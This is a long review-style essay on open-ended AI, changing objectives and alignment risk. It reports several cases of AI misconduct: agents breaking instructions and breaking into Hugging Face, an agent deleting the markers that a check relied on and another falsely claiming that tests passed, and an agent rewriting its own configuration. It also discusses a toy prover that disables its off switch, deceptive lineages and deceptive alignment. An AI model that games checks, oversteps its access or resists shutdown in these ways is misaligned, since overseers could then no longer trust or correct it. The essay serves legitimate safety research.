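An agent that saves a new system prompt changes it deliberately, and the old and new texts can be compared. When Qwen3-235B took over a drifted portfolio, the written goal stayed the same and only the behaviour changed. The coding agents are harder to classify. A language model that checked GPT-5 mini's messages classified most of its violations of the speed rule as planned, but GPT-5 mini never tried to replace the rule. Only part of what Saebo and colleagues measured is drift in the strict sense, meaning change that no one decides on.

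Deliberate edits can also add up to drift. GPT-4o chose each of its 101 versions of the prompt and gave a reason for each, but nothing in the run compared the last version with the first, and no one decided where the prompt should end up.

None of the four studies combined a goal the agent was already pursuing, the power to replace that goal, and a reason for the agent to expect that replacing it would affect the results. Stroganov's models started with an empty prompt, and two of the three instructions asked them to change it. Liang and colleagues' agents had to raise a fixed score that they could not rewrite. The trading and coding agents had written goals but no tool for changing them. The studies therefore do not test whether a language-model agent would behave like the theorem prover that refuses to take up painting. They also leave open what would happen if a self-written goal then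 guided further training of the weights.

An experiment could better test whether the trading agent protects its profit goal by giving it an instruction file it can edit and an easier goal to adopt. The experimenters would tell the agent in half the runs that the file will govern its next thirty steps, and in the other half that its edit will have no effect. If the agent is protecting its profit goal, it should refuse the easier goal more often when told that the file will govern its next steps.

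## Does endless novelty require changing the top-level objective?

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires only that an observer keep encountering things that are both new and learnable. If the definition is taken literally, a trivial program can satisfy it forever without revising any goal. Suppose a program adds one random digit to the end of a string at each step and prints the whole string. An observer who has seen $t$ outputs knows the first $t$ digits of output number $T$ and must guess the rest, getting nine in ten of them wrong on average, so the expected share of wrong digits is $0.9(1 - t/T)$. Like the earlier toy loss of $1 - t/T$, this satisfies both conditions forever, although the program's one instruction never changes. Few people would want such a program, so the dispute is about novelty that is worth having.

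Some researchers think a single well-chosen objective could drive worthwhile discovery indefinitely. Others would keep the top-level objective but think the criteria below it must keep changing. The most radical view is that a system must also be able to replace its top-level objective.

### A fixed reward for learning

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, proposes an objective that might never need replacing. The agent stores everything it observes. A part of it called the compressor looks for ever shorter descriptions of this record, and a shorter description means that the agent has found more regularity in the world. The agent's curiosity reward is the number of bits that each improvement saves:

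$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h).$$

Here $h$ is the record, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the compressors before and after learning, and $C(p,h)$ is the length in bits of $p$'s description of $h$. Both compressors have to describe the same record, because otherwise a longer record could hide an improvement. Schmidhuber also gives a version that counts speed, where halving the time needed to reproduce the record is worth one bit.

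Suppose the agent can spend its time on records of 1,000 bits each.

| What the agent observes | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room it knows to be dark | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| White noise on a screen | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Falling apples, before it knows the law | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| The same apples, once it knows the law | 250 | 250 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for short descriptions would stay in the dark room, and one rewarded for surprise would keep watching the noise. An agent rewarded for progress in shortening its descriptions gets no reward from either, because it already has a short description of the room and no shorter description of the noise exists. It watches the falling apples instead, but only until it has learned the law of falling. The 250 bits left in its description are then the law and the measurement errors.

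When something becomes boring, the agent must look elsewhere. Schmidhuber compares this to choosing a song. A listener should avoid both a song they have just heard ten times and one so strange that they can find no pattern in it. The best choice is unfamiliar but learnable, and it too will become boring. Each new interest is a subgoal, and the formula that produces these subgoals stays the same.

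Schmidhuber would allow extensive self-modification under this formula. He suggests giving a Gödel machine the expected sum of future curiosity rewards as its utility function, so that its proofs would concern progress in compression. With ordinary rewards, a Gödel machine may end up repeating one action as fast as possible, but such repetition would soon earn no curiosity reward.

How long the rewards could last depends on the world and on the learner. If the record stopped growing, the rewards from $n$ successive improvements would add up to

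$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[C(p_i,h)-C(p_{i+1},h)\big] = C(p_0,h)-C(p_n,h),$$

because the terms in between cancel. An agent can therefore never earn more than 1,000 bits from a description that starts at 1,000 bits, however cleverly it studies the record. It needs a steady supply of new observations that contain regularities it has not yet learned. A simple world could run out of these, leaving only noise. The learner might also reach its own limit first, since a compressor of fixed size can hold only so many regularities. In both cases learning would stop, but a new objective would not supply the missing regularities or a larger compressor.

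The formula probably also rewards some learning that isn't worthwhile. Suppose the agent finds a machine that prints 1,000-bit sequences, each generated from a new, randomly chosen 50-bit rule. Each time the agent works out a rule, it earns up to 950 bits of reward. There are more than a quadrillion such rules, so an agent that finds nothing more rewarding could spend its life on these puzzles.

Hughes and colleagues' definition would not count the puzzle machine as open-ended because, once the observer knows the format, earlier puzzles do not help with later ones. The program that adds a random digit meets their definition, but Schmidhuber's agent would soon get no reward from it, because the compressor would learn that each output is the previous one plus noise. So each fixed measure excludes the worthless stream that the other accepts.

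Schmidhuber supports the theory with examples from art, music and science but does not test it experimentally. He also assumes that explaining the record is good in itself. The theory gives a mechanism by which a fixed objective could keep producing new interests, but no estimate of how far a real system would get.

### Moving the criteria

Iacob and colleagues argue that fixed evaluation limits self-improving systems, because agents exhaust benchmarks, learn to game them, or work on tasks without benchmarks. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its learned evaluators during the search, choosing replacements by their accuracy on fixed, labelled data. They compare it with a similar search in which the evaluators stay frozen.

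At similar search cost, the gains from changing the criteria varied by task. The average grade for written proofs was 3.73 out of 7 either way, while the share of generated papers that a panel of AI reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 38.8%. On programming, Iacob and colleagues compared the best agents that the searches found, and the gains were 1.8 percentage points on Polyglot and 7.1 on a newer benchmark, DeepSWE. Each comparison rests on a single run per method, so chance could account for the smaller gains.

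The gain in paper writing looks more solid, although no human read the papers. One of the four reviewers came from the moving-criteria search, but without it the average acceptance rate still rises from 25.7% to 42.0%. The strictest reviewer accepted almost no papers from either system (1% and 2%).

These runs provide little evidence about endless improvement. The best paper writer from the moving-criteria search scored 40.5%, but took about five times as many tokens to find as the one that scored 38.8%. The 1.7-point difference is well within the margin of error of about 5 points. On DeepSWE, the search with fixed criteria stopped finding better coders while the moving-criteria search kept finding them, which is evidence that moving criteria can delay a plateau. But scores on this benchmark cannot exceed 100%, so even a longer run could not have shown endless improvement.

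The only comparison with repeated runs changed the tasks but not the evaluator. It reused Zhang and colleagues' robot task, which scores agents on walking during the search and on jumping in the test. All five runs produced a jumping robot when the walking task grew harder during the search, compared with three of five when it stayed the same. If the two methods were equally good, two failures among the ten runs would both occur in the runs with the unchanged task about 22% of the time.

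The system's timetable would also cause trouble in an endless run, because it considers new evaluators at checkpoints that lie further and further apart. If the first checkpoint comes after 100 evaluations and each later one at twice the count of the last, a run of 102,400 evaluations has 11 checkpoints, and doubling its length adds only one more. This sensibly limits the rescoring of old results, but the criteria would change ever more rarely.

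The labelled data that anchor the evaluators create another limit, because an evaluator cannot be more than 100% accurate on them. Iacob and colleagues recognize that this may cap the evaluators' quality, so they collect papers and patches that a displaced evaluator had accepted and reward later evaluators for rejecting them. This provides new test cases after each replacement, but it treats every accepted paper as a mistake, so a good reviewer would lose points for recognizing an excellent paper written by the system.

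Another comparison suggests that finding better criteria may matter more than changing them continually. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that adds new scoring functions when it finds faults in its results. In a search for antibiotics, a version with fixed objectives raised the molecules' predicted antibacterial activity but made them less suitable as drugs, and SAGA corrected this by adding objectives. But REINVENT4, an older molecule-generating program that cannot revise its objectives, also produced better results when Du and colleagues gave it the objectives SAGA had found.

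### Leaving the top open

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence starts with a goal. Intelligence is commonly defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They object that setting a goal already defines a problem to be solved, so this definition leaves out the intelligence needed to find or form the problem. A single goal that covered everything would not help, they argue, because any action that served one part of it would work against another. An agent therefore needs a particular point of view, and they want to explain how it acquires one.

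Their answer is individuation, a concept from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. In individuation, a distinct thing with its own boundary and values forms through interactions among parts that do not fit together at first. They give the example of a market in which vendors initially ask different prices for the same product. As information spreads, the prices converge on a value that nobody had set in advance. The thing that forms can keep changing, with each version sharing most of its parts with the previous one, and after many steps it may become radically different. Their main example is biological evolution, which produces solutions to problems that no one had formulated.

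Weinbaum and Veitas argue that a value guides behaviour but also limits it, because an agent that has achieved or maximized a value has exhausted its potential for further exploration. This is convincing for a goal that an agent can complete, but less convincing for Schmidhuber's reward, which the agent can keep earning as long as the world contains something new to learn.

Their objection to starting with a goal does apply to Schmidhuber's agent. The agent treats a song, a baby or a war only as data to compress, and its formula doesn't allow it to care about anything else. But this may limit the agent's values more than the amount of novelty it can produce. Weinbaum and Veitas leave a measure of open-ended intelligence and a working simulation to future research. They also note that such an unpredictable process may be hard to put to practical use.

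Goertzel's *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond* applies Weaver's ideas to AI motivation. He objects to governing a whole system by expected reward, because averaging good and bad outcomes discards information. Suppose one action is equally likely to earn 10 points or lose 10, and another always earns 0. Both have the same expected reward, but a system that kept the first action's two outcomes separate might learn what distinguishes them, and then redefine the action or even the reward. He wants the system to be able to revise its reward function as it revises its other ideas. An observer may be able to tell in hindsight which goals the system was pursuing, but Goertzel thinks that predicting its goals after a radical transformation will generally be infeasible.

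He then asks what would guide the revisions. He says a system doesn't need any top-level motivation, but he proposes one: to maintain itself as an individual while also growing into something that its present self could not understand. These aims conflict because a radical change threatens the individual that undergoes it. He therefore turns to paraconsistent logic, which allows a statement to be both true and false without implying that every statement is true.

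If this motivation determines which revisions the system accepts, it is a fixed top-level objective, although a very broad one. Goertzel could reply that it is not an ordinary objective, because the same change can count as both a success and a failure under it. But then the system would need some other standard for deciding which changes to accept.

If a system replaces its goals according to a rule, an engineer could build a second system whose fixed objective is to follow that rule, and it would produce the same artifacts. In this strict sense, endless novelty cannot require changing the top-level objective. The useful question is whether a narrower fixed objective, one that rules some things out, could produce as much worthwhile novelty.

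### Changing the rules of thought

A related argument comes from research on creativity. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three forms. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity searches a conceptual space, a style of thinking defined by rules, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For example, Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the constraint that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, which allowed benzene to be a ring and opened up the field of aromatic chemistry. Many theorists consider transformation the most profound form, according to *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

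If the deepest novelty comes from changing rules, a system that cannot change its highest rule might seem to have a ceiling. But Kekulé changed an assumption about what molecules could look like, and he could do so while still trying to explain benzene. Rules about what a searcher can propose are different from the standard by which the searcher judges proposals. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) builds this distinction into a method for language models. Direct search draws a solution $s$ given the problem $P$, its fixed requirements $H$ and some changeable assumptions $R$. Transformational search first draws new assumptions $R'$ and then a solution:

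$$p(R' \mid P,H,R)\; p(s \mid P,H,R').$$

The requirements $H$ appear in both steps, so the method changes the assumptions without changing what counts as a solution.

Boden discusses Geraint Wiggins's objection that transformation is just exploration at a higher level, a search through possible sets of rules. She replies that transformation alters some of the initial rules, while exploration alters none. But she also describes genetic algorithms, which randomly change a program's rules, as rules that change other rules but stay the same themselves. Her account of transformation therefore does not require every rule to be open to change.

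Two of her examples suggest that unrestricted change can be a handicap. Karl Sims wrote a program that evolves images, with a person choosing which ones breed. It can nest one image-making program inside another, so an image may look nothing like its parents. The program cannot sustain a style, and people who try to steer it toward certain colours or shapes soon become frustrated. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, such as adjusting a number. The resulting images still had his style, though he could not have imagined them himself.

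Boden also describes a case in which a fixed target led to a new kind of capacity. Researchers at the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to evolve electronic circuits that would oscillate. One circuit evolved into a primitive radio receiver, which picked up and modified a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Critics had claimed that an artificial system could improve an existing sensor but never evolve a new one. The novelty came from unplanned physical properties of the laboratory, including a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in, so Boden doubts that researchers could produce such results reliably.

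### Fixed objectives and bounded objectives

Systems often stop improving under fixed objectives, but the cause may be that the objective is bounded. Consider two instructions, "solve these 200 tasks" and "solve a task that no earlier agent could solve". Both are fixed, because no one ever edits the sentence. But the first is bounded. Once an agent solves all 200 tasks, no later agent can score higher. The second has no final state as long as there are more tasks to find. If $S(a_i)$ is the set of tasks that agent $i$ can solve, agent $n$ succeeds when

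$$S(a_n) \setminus \bigcup_{i<n} S(a_i) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that it can solve at least one task outside the combined abilities of its predecessors. Suppose the first agent solves tasks 1 and 2, the next solves 2 and 3, and another solves 1 and 3. The second agent succeeds because of task 3. The third solves just as many tasks but fails, because its predecessors had already covered them. Each success raises the standard for later agents without changing a word of the objective. It also makes evaluation more expensive, because the system has to run every earlier agent on each newly proposed task.

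A plateau on a finite benchmark therefore doesn't show that the top-level objective must change, and may not even show that the objective is at fault. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) distinguishes searches limited by hard constraints from those limited by their own biases. A biased search keeps returning to the same region even though nothing prevents it from going elsewhere. Such a bias is another possible cause of the plateau that Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents reached.

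Unbounded objectives also have a weakness, which is that novelty is easy to fake. An agent could write a random 20-digit number into its own code and propose the task of printing that number. Its predecessors would almost certainly fail at this task. Each later agent could do the same with another number, and this could continue for longer than anyone could run the system, with nothing useful produced. Banning stored answers would still leave other trivial tasks, so preventing this in general requires some way to judge whether a new task is worth solving.

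### Who judges what is worthwhile

Boden defines a creative idea as one that is both new and valuable, and identifying one requires social judgement. That judgement can be slow. Doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that they could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands, and Vincent van Gogh sold only one painting in his lifetime. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden predicts that generating new ideas with AI will be easier than automating their evaluation.

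Designers could get the judgement from people, a language model or a formula. People can judge, as they do in Sims's program, but they would struggle to keep up with a fast system. A language model can stand in for them, as in OMNI, but if its weights are frozen, it may fail to recognize the value of a field that did not exist when its training ended. A formula such as Schmidhuber's needs no judge, but it would reward the puzzle machine.

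A designer could also reward a result when others use it later. This rule stays fixed while the results it rewards change with the users' needs. The 20-digit numbers would earn nothing unless someone had a use for them. But if the users are artificial agents that earn rewards for using results, they might trade numbers with one another just to collect the rewards.

All of these options can work under a fixed top-level objective, such as "make things that people will find valuable". Letting the system change that objective would help if it needed to correct a mistaken idea of what is worthwhile and could not do so by any standard it already had.

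Semmelweis's case does not seem to require changing the top-level objective. His critics needed to change their beliefs about handwashing, but they could have done so while still aiming to save patients. Van Gogh's case is harder, because the standards for a good painting may have changed. Boden notes that the criteria for judging science are relatively stable, while those for art and fashion are not. The case for a changeable top-level objective may therefore be stronger in the arts than in science.

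### An experiment that could decide

No system in the comparisons above could replace its top-level objective. Iacob and colleagues kept the scoring software and labelled data fixed for both methods, and Du and colleagues set the main goals of the antibiotic search themselves. Liang and colleagues' coding agents could edit their values but not their score.

A direct comparison could use mathematics, because a proof checker can confirm that a result is correct whether or not it is interesting. Every system would start with the same language model, computing budget and objective, such as finding theorems that make other theorems easier to prove. This objective is unbounded, so if a system that kept it fixed stopped producing new results, the reason would not be that it had completed the objective.

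| Version | Criteria | Top-level objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | Fixed | Fixed |
| Moving criteria | System may revise them | Fixed |
| Open top | System may revise them | System may replace it |
| Imposed changes | System may revise them | Experimenters replace it, copying the timing and wording from a different open-top run |

The version with imposed changes tests whether any benefit comes from the system choosing its own objectives. A system might do better simply because a new instruction stops it from repeating itself, and in that case the copied changes should help too.

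Mathematicians would rate a random sample of theorems from each system without knowing which system produced them. Using the original objective alone would bias the test against the open-top system, which might have stopped pursuing it, and a system judged by its own final objective could win by choosing something easy. New panels would rate the same theorems again years later, because the first panel might overlook something valuable. The experimenters could also train a separate model on each system's early output and test whether that system's later output is still both surprising and learnable.

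No experiment can run forever, but the experimenters could look for signs of slowing by repeatedly doubling the computing budget and counting the worthwhile new theorems in each added stretch. A system with a steady rate of discovery might produce 10, 20, 40 and 80 in successive stretches, while one approaching a limit might produce 10, 14, 9 and 3.

If the system with moving criteria slows down while the open-top system continues, and the imposed changes do not help, that would be good evidence that the open-top system's own changes to its objective matter. If the version with moving criteria keeps pace, an open top is unnecessary, at least up to the largest budget. If all four slow down at the same point, the language model may be the limit, and the experimenters could repeat the comparison with a stronger one.

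Each version would need many more than five runs. In the jumping experiment, one method succeeded in all five runs and the other in three of five, a difference that could easily have been luck. With the same success rates over 20 runs per method, there would be eight failures. If the methods were equally good, all eight would occur in one particular method less than 0.2% of the time.

The wording of the starting objective could also decide the outcome. A broad objective such as "advance mathematics" would allow the system with moving criteria to do almost anything the open-top system could, while a narrow one would favour the open-top system. The experimenters should therefore repeat the comparison with several objectives, from narrow to broad. If the open-top system's advantage disappears as the objective broadens, designers could get the same novelty by writing a broader objective and leaving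 it fixed.

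## Which changes of objective threaten alignment?

An aligned system pursues what its designers or users intend and remains open to their correction. An open-ended system can lose either property even if its top-level objective stays the same. A new subgoal can do harm while every other aim stays as people wrote it, and a system that influences its own evaluator can raise its scores without doing better work. Replacing the top-level objective is the most radical change and makes later behaviour harder to predict, but it may also be the only way to remove an objective that was wrong from the start.

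### Harmful means to a harmless end

The battery system's top-level objective, better car batteries, is harmless. But more computing time would let it simulate more compounds, so it might adopt the subgoal of running simulations on another department's computers without permission. Neither its energy score nor its fire-safety score would fall if it did this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a more extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

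Some means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, would help with almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies it to human control. An early shutdown reduces how much a system achieves of any goal that takes time.

A theorem prover that proves one theorem every two days would prove ten in its last twenty days. If there is a 20% chance that its engineers will shut it down halfway through, the expected number falls to $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$. If it spent one day disabling the off switch, it would prove 9.5 theorems on average in the remaining nineteen days. A prover whose objective counts only theorems would therefore disable the switch. If its objective also treated tampering as a loss of more than half a theorem, it would leave the switch alone.

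There is some evidence that current agents take such steps. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents low-stakes tasks in a computer terminal and tested whether they would break an instruction when doing so was more useful for a goal. They broke the instruction in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The researchers deliberately varied the monitoring, the clarity of the instructions and whether an honest route was available, so this rate depends on their mix of scenarios and does not estimate how often agents break instructions in ordinary use.

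The research organisation METR (2026) rates incidents by how deceptively the agent behaved and by its "overreach", meaning how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by acquiring or using resources it was not meant to have. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. They apparently did so mainly to understand how they were scored, and they joined in despite recognizing that this was outside their tasks. Getting a good score is a harmless aim, and the agents could do harm without changing it.

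*Institutional AI* (January 2026) cited a review that found no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking in existing systems. The break-in may not be an example either, since the agents apparently sought information about their scoring rather than control over people.

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe conflates several claims. One is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. Another is that many agents would pursue power, and a third, much stronger claim is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The theorem prover, by contrast, disables its off switch only because it values nothing except theorems.

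Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand their instructions as badly as Russell's hypothetical system does. He told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this is one conversation, and a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face evidently understood the limits of their assignment and still exceeded them.

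Gallow found that instrumental rationality gives agents with random desires only a bias towards certain choices. *The Veto Variable* replies that if an agent's goal requires continued operation, an early shutdown leaves the agent worse off by that goal, whether or not there is any general bias. An agent that also has other concerns could still accept the shutdown.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little. One cannot always say which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing what it ultimately wants. He expects the idea to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The risk from subgoals could therefore grow as systems become more capable, even if their objectives never change.

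Banning subgoals would be impractical because an agent needs them to plan. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats them as structural features to manage rather than failures to eliminate. For the battery system, this could mean limiting which computers it can reach, even if it decides that reaching others would be useful.

### A judge within the system's reach

A system can raise its score without improving if it controls the evidence used to judge it. This happened in a side experiment with the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. When the record of its earlier work grew very long, the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote that a program's tests had passed when it had not run them. The experimenters asked the system to fix this.

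Each agent received a score from 0 to 2 on three programming problems. An agent earned up to one point for a record without false reports. Once it had achieved that, it could earn up to another point for using tools every time it called the language model. To detect false reports, a checking program relied on marks that the agent's own code left in the record whenever it actually used a tool.

The loop ran for 150 rounds. One agent legitimately scored 1.67, after its ancestors had improved the record-keeping and tried approaches such as deleting invented tool reports from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem, by removing the marks that the check relied on, which it had been told to leave alone. It did this even though the experimenters had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they observed this kind of gaming more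 often when they left the code visible.

The agent had edited only its own code, as the design allowed, and left the scoring rule unchanged. But part of that code produced the evidence for the score. Other things being equal, the score would also favour the cheating agent over the honest one as a parent for later agents.

Over many generations, such a preference can shape a whole population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. The model calls this allocation fitness. Suppose that fitness adds genuine capability $c$ and skill at deceiving the evaluators $d$:

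$$f = c + d.$$

An honest line with $c = 0.7$ and $d = 0$ has a fitness of 0.7. A less capable but deceptive line with $c = 0.6$ and $d = 0.2$ has a fitness of 0.8. If both lines only copy themselves and start with equal shares, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by a factor of $0.8/0.7$ each generation. After twenty generations, the deceptive line makes up about 94% of the population.

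Harris proves a more general result for lines of systems that redesign themselves. If fitness has an upper limit, and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself, then fitness converges to the highest value the lines can reach. Selection therefore produces systems that are both capable and deceptive if deception adds to fitness. The model leaves out communication between systems and assumes that the way they design successors does not respond to what people do.

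Harris suggests reducing this risk by allocating resources according to purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. The false tool reports show a limit to this advice, because an agent defeated an automated check that relied on records the agent could edit.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about deception in a simulated population of models. Most of the alignment strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well but had little true value. Only a combination of better evaluators and tests that adapted to the models improved all three of fitness, the share of deceptive beliefs and true value. It is unclear how closely these simulated beliefs resemble those of real language models.

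Freezing the judge is also only a partial solution, because a system can outgrow it. In *J-Zero* (2026), one model sets problems, another solves them and a judge scores the answers. When the experimenters froze the judge, the solver eventually became good enough that the judge's scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones. A judge that kept training alongside the solver remained useful for longer.

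In the systems that *VeriEvolve* (2026) reviews, including the one by Iacob and colleagues, a revised evaluator still has to pass an outside check, such as human grades or a formal proof checker. This is a good answer to the worry about changing criteria, but not every system has such a check. J-Zero's judge improves without external data or human feedback, so if it began to give higher scores to answers that merely looked convincing, nothing outside the loop would correct it.

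### Lower changes that reach the top

A system can stop serving its top-level objective even if the written objective stays the same. This can happen when a subgoal outlasts its purpose, as it did for the trading agents that kept their low-emission shares after the temporary emissions goal had ended. A subgoal is safe only as long as something still checks it against the objective it serves. Otherwise, the system may keep pursuing it for its own sake.

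The agents that collected surplus keys in the maze may be a case of this. Thorstad cites them but expects such mistakes to become rarer as training covers more situations. A model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge can easily explain why hoarding keys is pointless. But Menon and colleagues found agents that identified the right goal and still had trouble pursuing it, so being able to explain a mistake does not guarantee that an agent will avoid it.

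A criterion can replace the intended objective in the same way, as the battery system's unanchored judges did. If an AI reviewer is biased towards papers written by AI, training a system on its verdicts would favour whatever the reviewer rates highly, even if the system's instructions ask for useful papers.

Other subgoals leave the top-level objective unchanged but affect who can change it. If the theorem prover disables its off switch, its only objective is still to prove theorems, but its engineers have lost one way to stop it if that objective turns out to be a mistake. A subgoal of preventing edits to its instructions would stop the engineers from correcting the objective at all.

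### Evolution and human appetites

Researchers often compare such takeovers to the evolution of human appetites. Evolution favoured traits that led to more offspring, but people act on their own desires. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of our taste for sweet food, which helped our ancestors find scarce nutrition and now makes us overweight. Similarly, contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without producing offspring.

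Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, use the example of evolution to distinguish three things. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including safety. The explicit incentives are the pressures the experimenter builds into the search. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue. In evolution, the explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, and hunger was one of the agent incentives that resulted.

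Sexual desire stayed much the same when contraception became popular. The environment changed, as it did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun. The analogy therefore shows how selection can produce goals that only partly match its criterion, but not how an agent might rewrite its own goals.

Evolution also differs from AI development in that it had no designer whose intentions could be violated, and Ecoffet and colleagues have to treat it as if its ideal objective were to produce beneficial intelligence. It selected brains only indirectly, through the genes that build them, and for most of human history nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. *Scheming AIs* (2023) suggests a closer analogy, in which evolution selects directly among brains that can already represent reproductive fitness as a goal.

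A language model can represent its designers' intentions, so training may be more likely to produce the intended goal than evolution was. But *Scheming AIs* describes a more worrying outcome, in which agents understand what the selection process rewards and pursue it only to gain power they can later use to pursue other values.

Harris points out that biological mutations are small and random, while an AI system could design a successor that has little in common with it. Errors could therefore spread much faster among AI systems than they did in human evolution. But nobody supervised human evolution, whereas people can decide, at least for now, which AI systems receive computing power.

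Ecoffet and colleagues also give two examples of people trying to direct living systems. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that directed selection can reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But cane toads released in Australia to control pests damaged ecosystems and failed to control the pests.

### Why a certificate of alignment can expire

Suppose that inspectors examine an open-ended system and find it aligned. Sheth and colleagues argue that this finding may not hold for what the system produces later. They write $M_t$ for the inspectors' predictive model after seeing $t$ artifacts, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t, A_{t'})$ for the alignment loss that this model assigns to a later artifact $A_{t'}$. A low loss means that the artifact fits human values well. The inspectors certify the artifact if its expected loss is no greater than a threshold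 $\epsilon$. The certificate fails if

$$\exists\, t < t' < t^{*}:\quad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t, A_{t'})] \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t, A_{t^{*}})] > \epsilon,$$

which means that one artifact passes and a later one does not.

Suppose the inspectors set the threshold $\epsilon$ at 0.05 and expect a loss of 0.01 for the system's next artifact. If each further artifact adds 0.002 to the expected loss, the certificate covers that artifact and only the $(0.05 - 0.01)/0.002 = 20$ after it.

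Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that this failure does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. A system could produce surprising theorems forever without producing a harmful one, because a theorem can be hard to predict and still fit human values. The formula describes how a certificate could fail but gives no reason to expect that it will.

The formula also does not mention the system's objective, so an agent with a fixed objective can satisfy it too, as the CoinRun agent would have done if inspectors had watched it only on the training levels. But a change of top-level objective makes an early failure more likely. Sheth and colleagues, comparing open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, point out that observers can at least predict that a system optimizing a fixed reward will favour actions that earn a high reward. If the system can replace its objective, inspectors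 lose this basis for prediction and no longer have any reason to expect the loss to rise by only 0.002 per artifact.

This argument is weaker for open-ended systems with fixed top-level objectives, but a fixed objective makes a system predictable only if the system has learned to pursue it.

One relevant case concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run with access to their own accounts and files. According to a report, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. The case shows that an agent can rewrite instructions meant to guide it. The report does not establish whether the agent's overall purpose changed or only the way it worked.

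Proposed remedies include supervising the system throughout a run and limiting how much each artifact may differ from the last. Because an open-ended system is learnable, inspectors who keep watching it should get better at predicting what it will do. They can then renew the certificate if they can inspect new artifacts faster than the risk grows.

### When should a system outgrow its objective?

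Sheth and colleagues agree with Ecoffet and colleagues that creativity and control are in tension. But Sheth and colleagues consider an agent's departure from its original incentives a kind of misalignment, while Ecoffet and colleagues argue that it is sometimes desirable. If people had ruthlessly maximized reproduction, they would have eliminated as inefficient much of what makes human life worthwhile, including art, love and justice. Instead, they used reason to question their inherited desires and pursue other ends.

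This argument has a gap, since people use human standards when they approve of their departure from evolution. If evolution had intentions, it could reasonably call humanity an alignment failure. An AI system that rejected its designers' objectives might likewise approve of the result by its new standards, while its designers might not.

Ecoffet and colleagues note that if moral realism were true, meaning that some ethical rules are objective facts, capable agents might be more likely to reach the same moral judgements as people through reasoning. But philosophers still dispute moral realism, and Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim that it would make open-ended systems safe.

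Some of the dispute is about how predictable such systems are, which experiments could measure. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running an open-ended search for a while, copying its state, and letting the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies end up pursuing similar things, designers may be able to steer the process by choosing its starting conditions. If they diverge widely, a safety test on one copy would reveal little about the others.

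### A wrong objective that stays in place

A system can also threaten alignment by refusing to change its objective. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent agent with the goal of making paperclips uses all the planet's resources to make them, although it understands how trivial the goal is. Ecoffet and colleagues warn more generally that a powerful system with a fixed, slightly flawed objective may have reason to take extreme actions. A realistic agent, which resists correction of its goal, might even behave well during training to avoid being modified. This possibility is known as deceptive alignment.

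Whether to allow changes at the top therefore depends on how likely the original objective is to be wrong, and on who makes the changes. Let $w$ be the chance that the objective is wrong at the start. Suppose that the system may replace it but has no reliable standard for choosing a better one, so that with probability $f$ it turns a wrong objective into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one. The chance that it ends up with a wrong objective is then

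$$w(1-f) + (1-w)f = w + f(1-2w).$$

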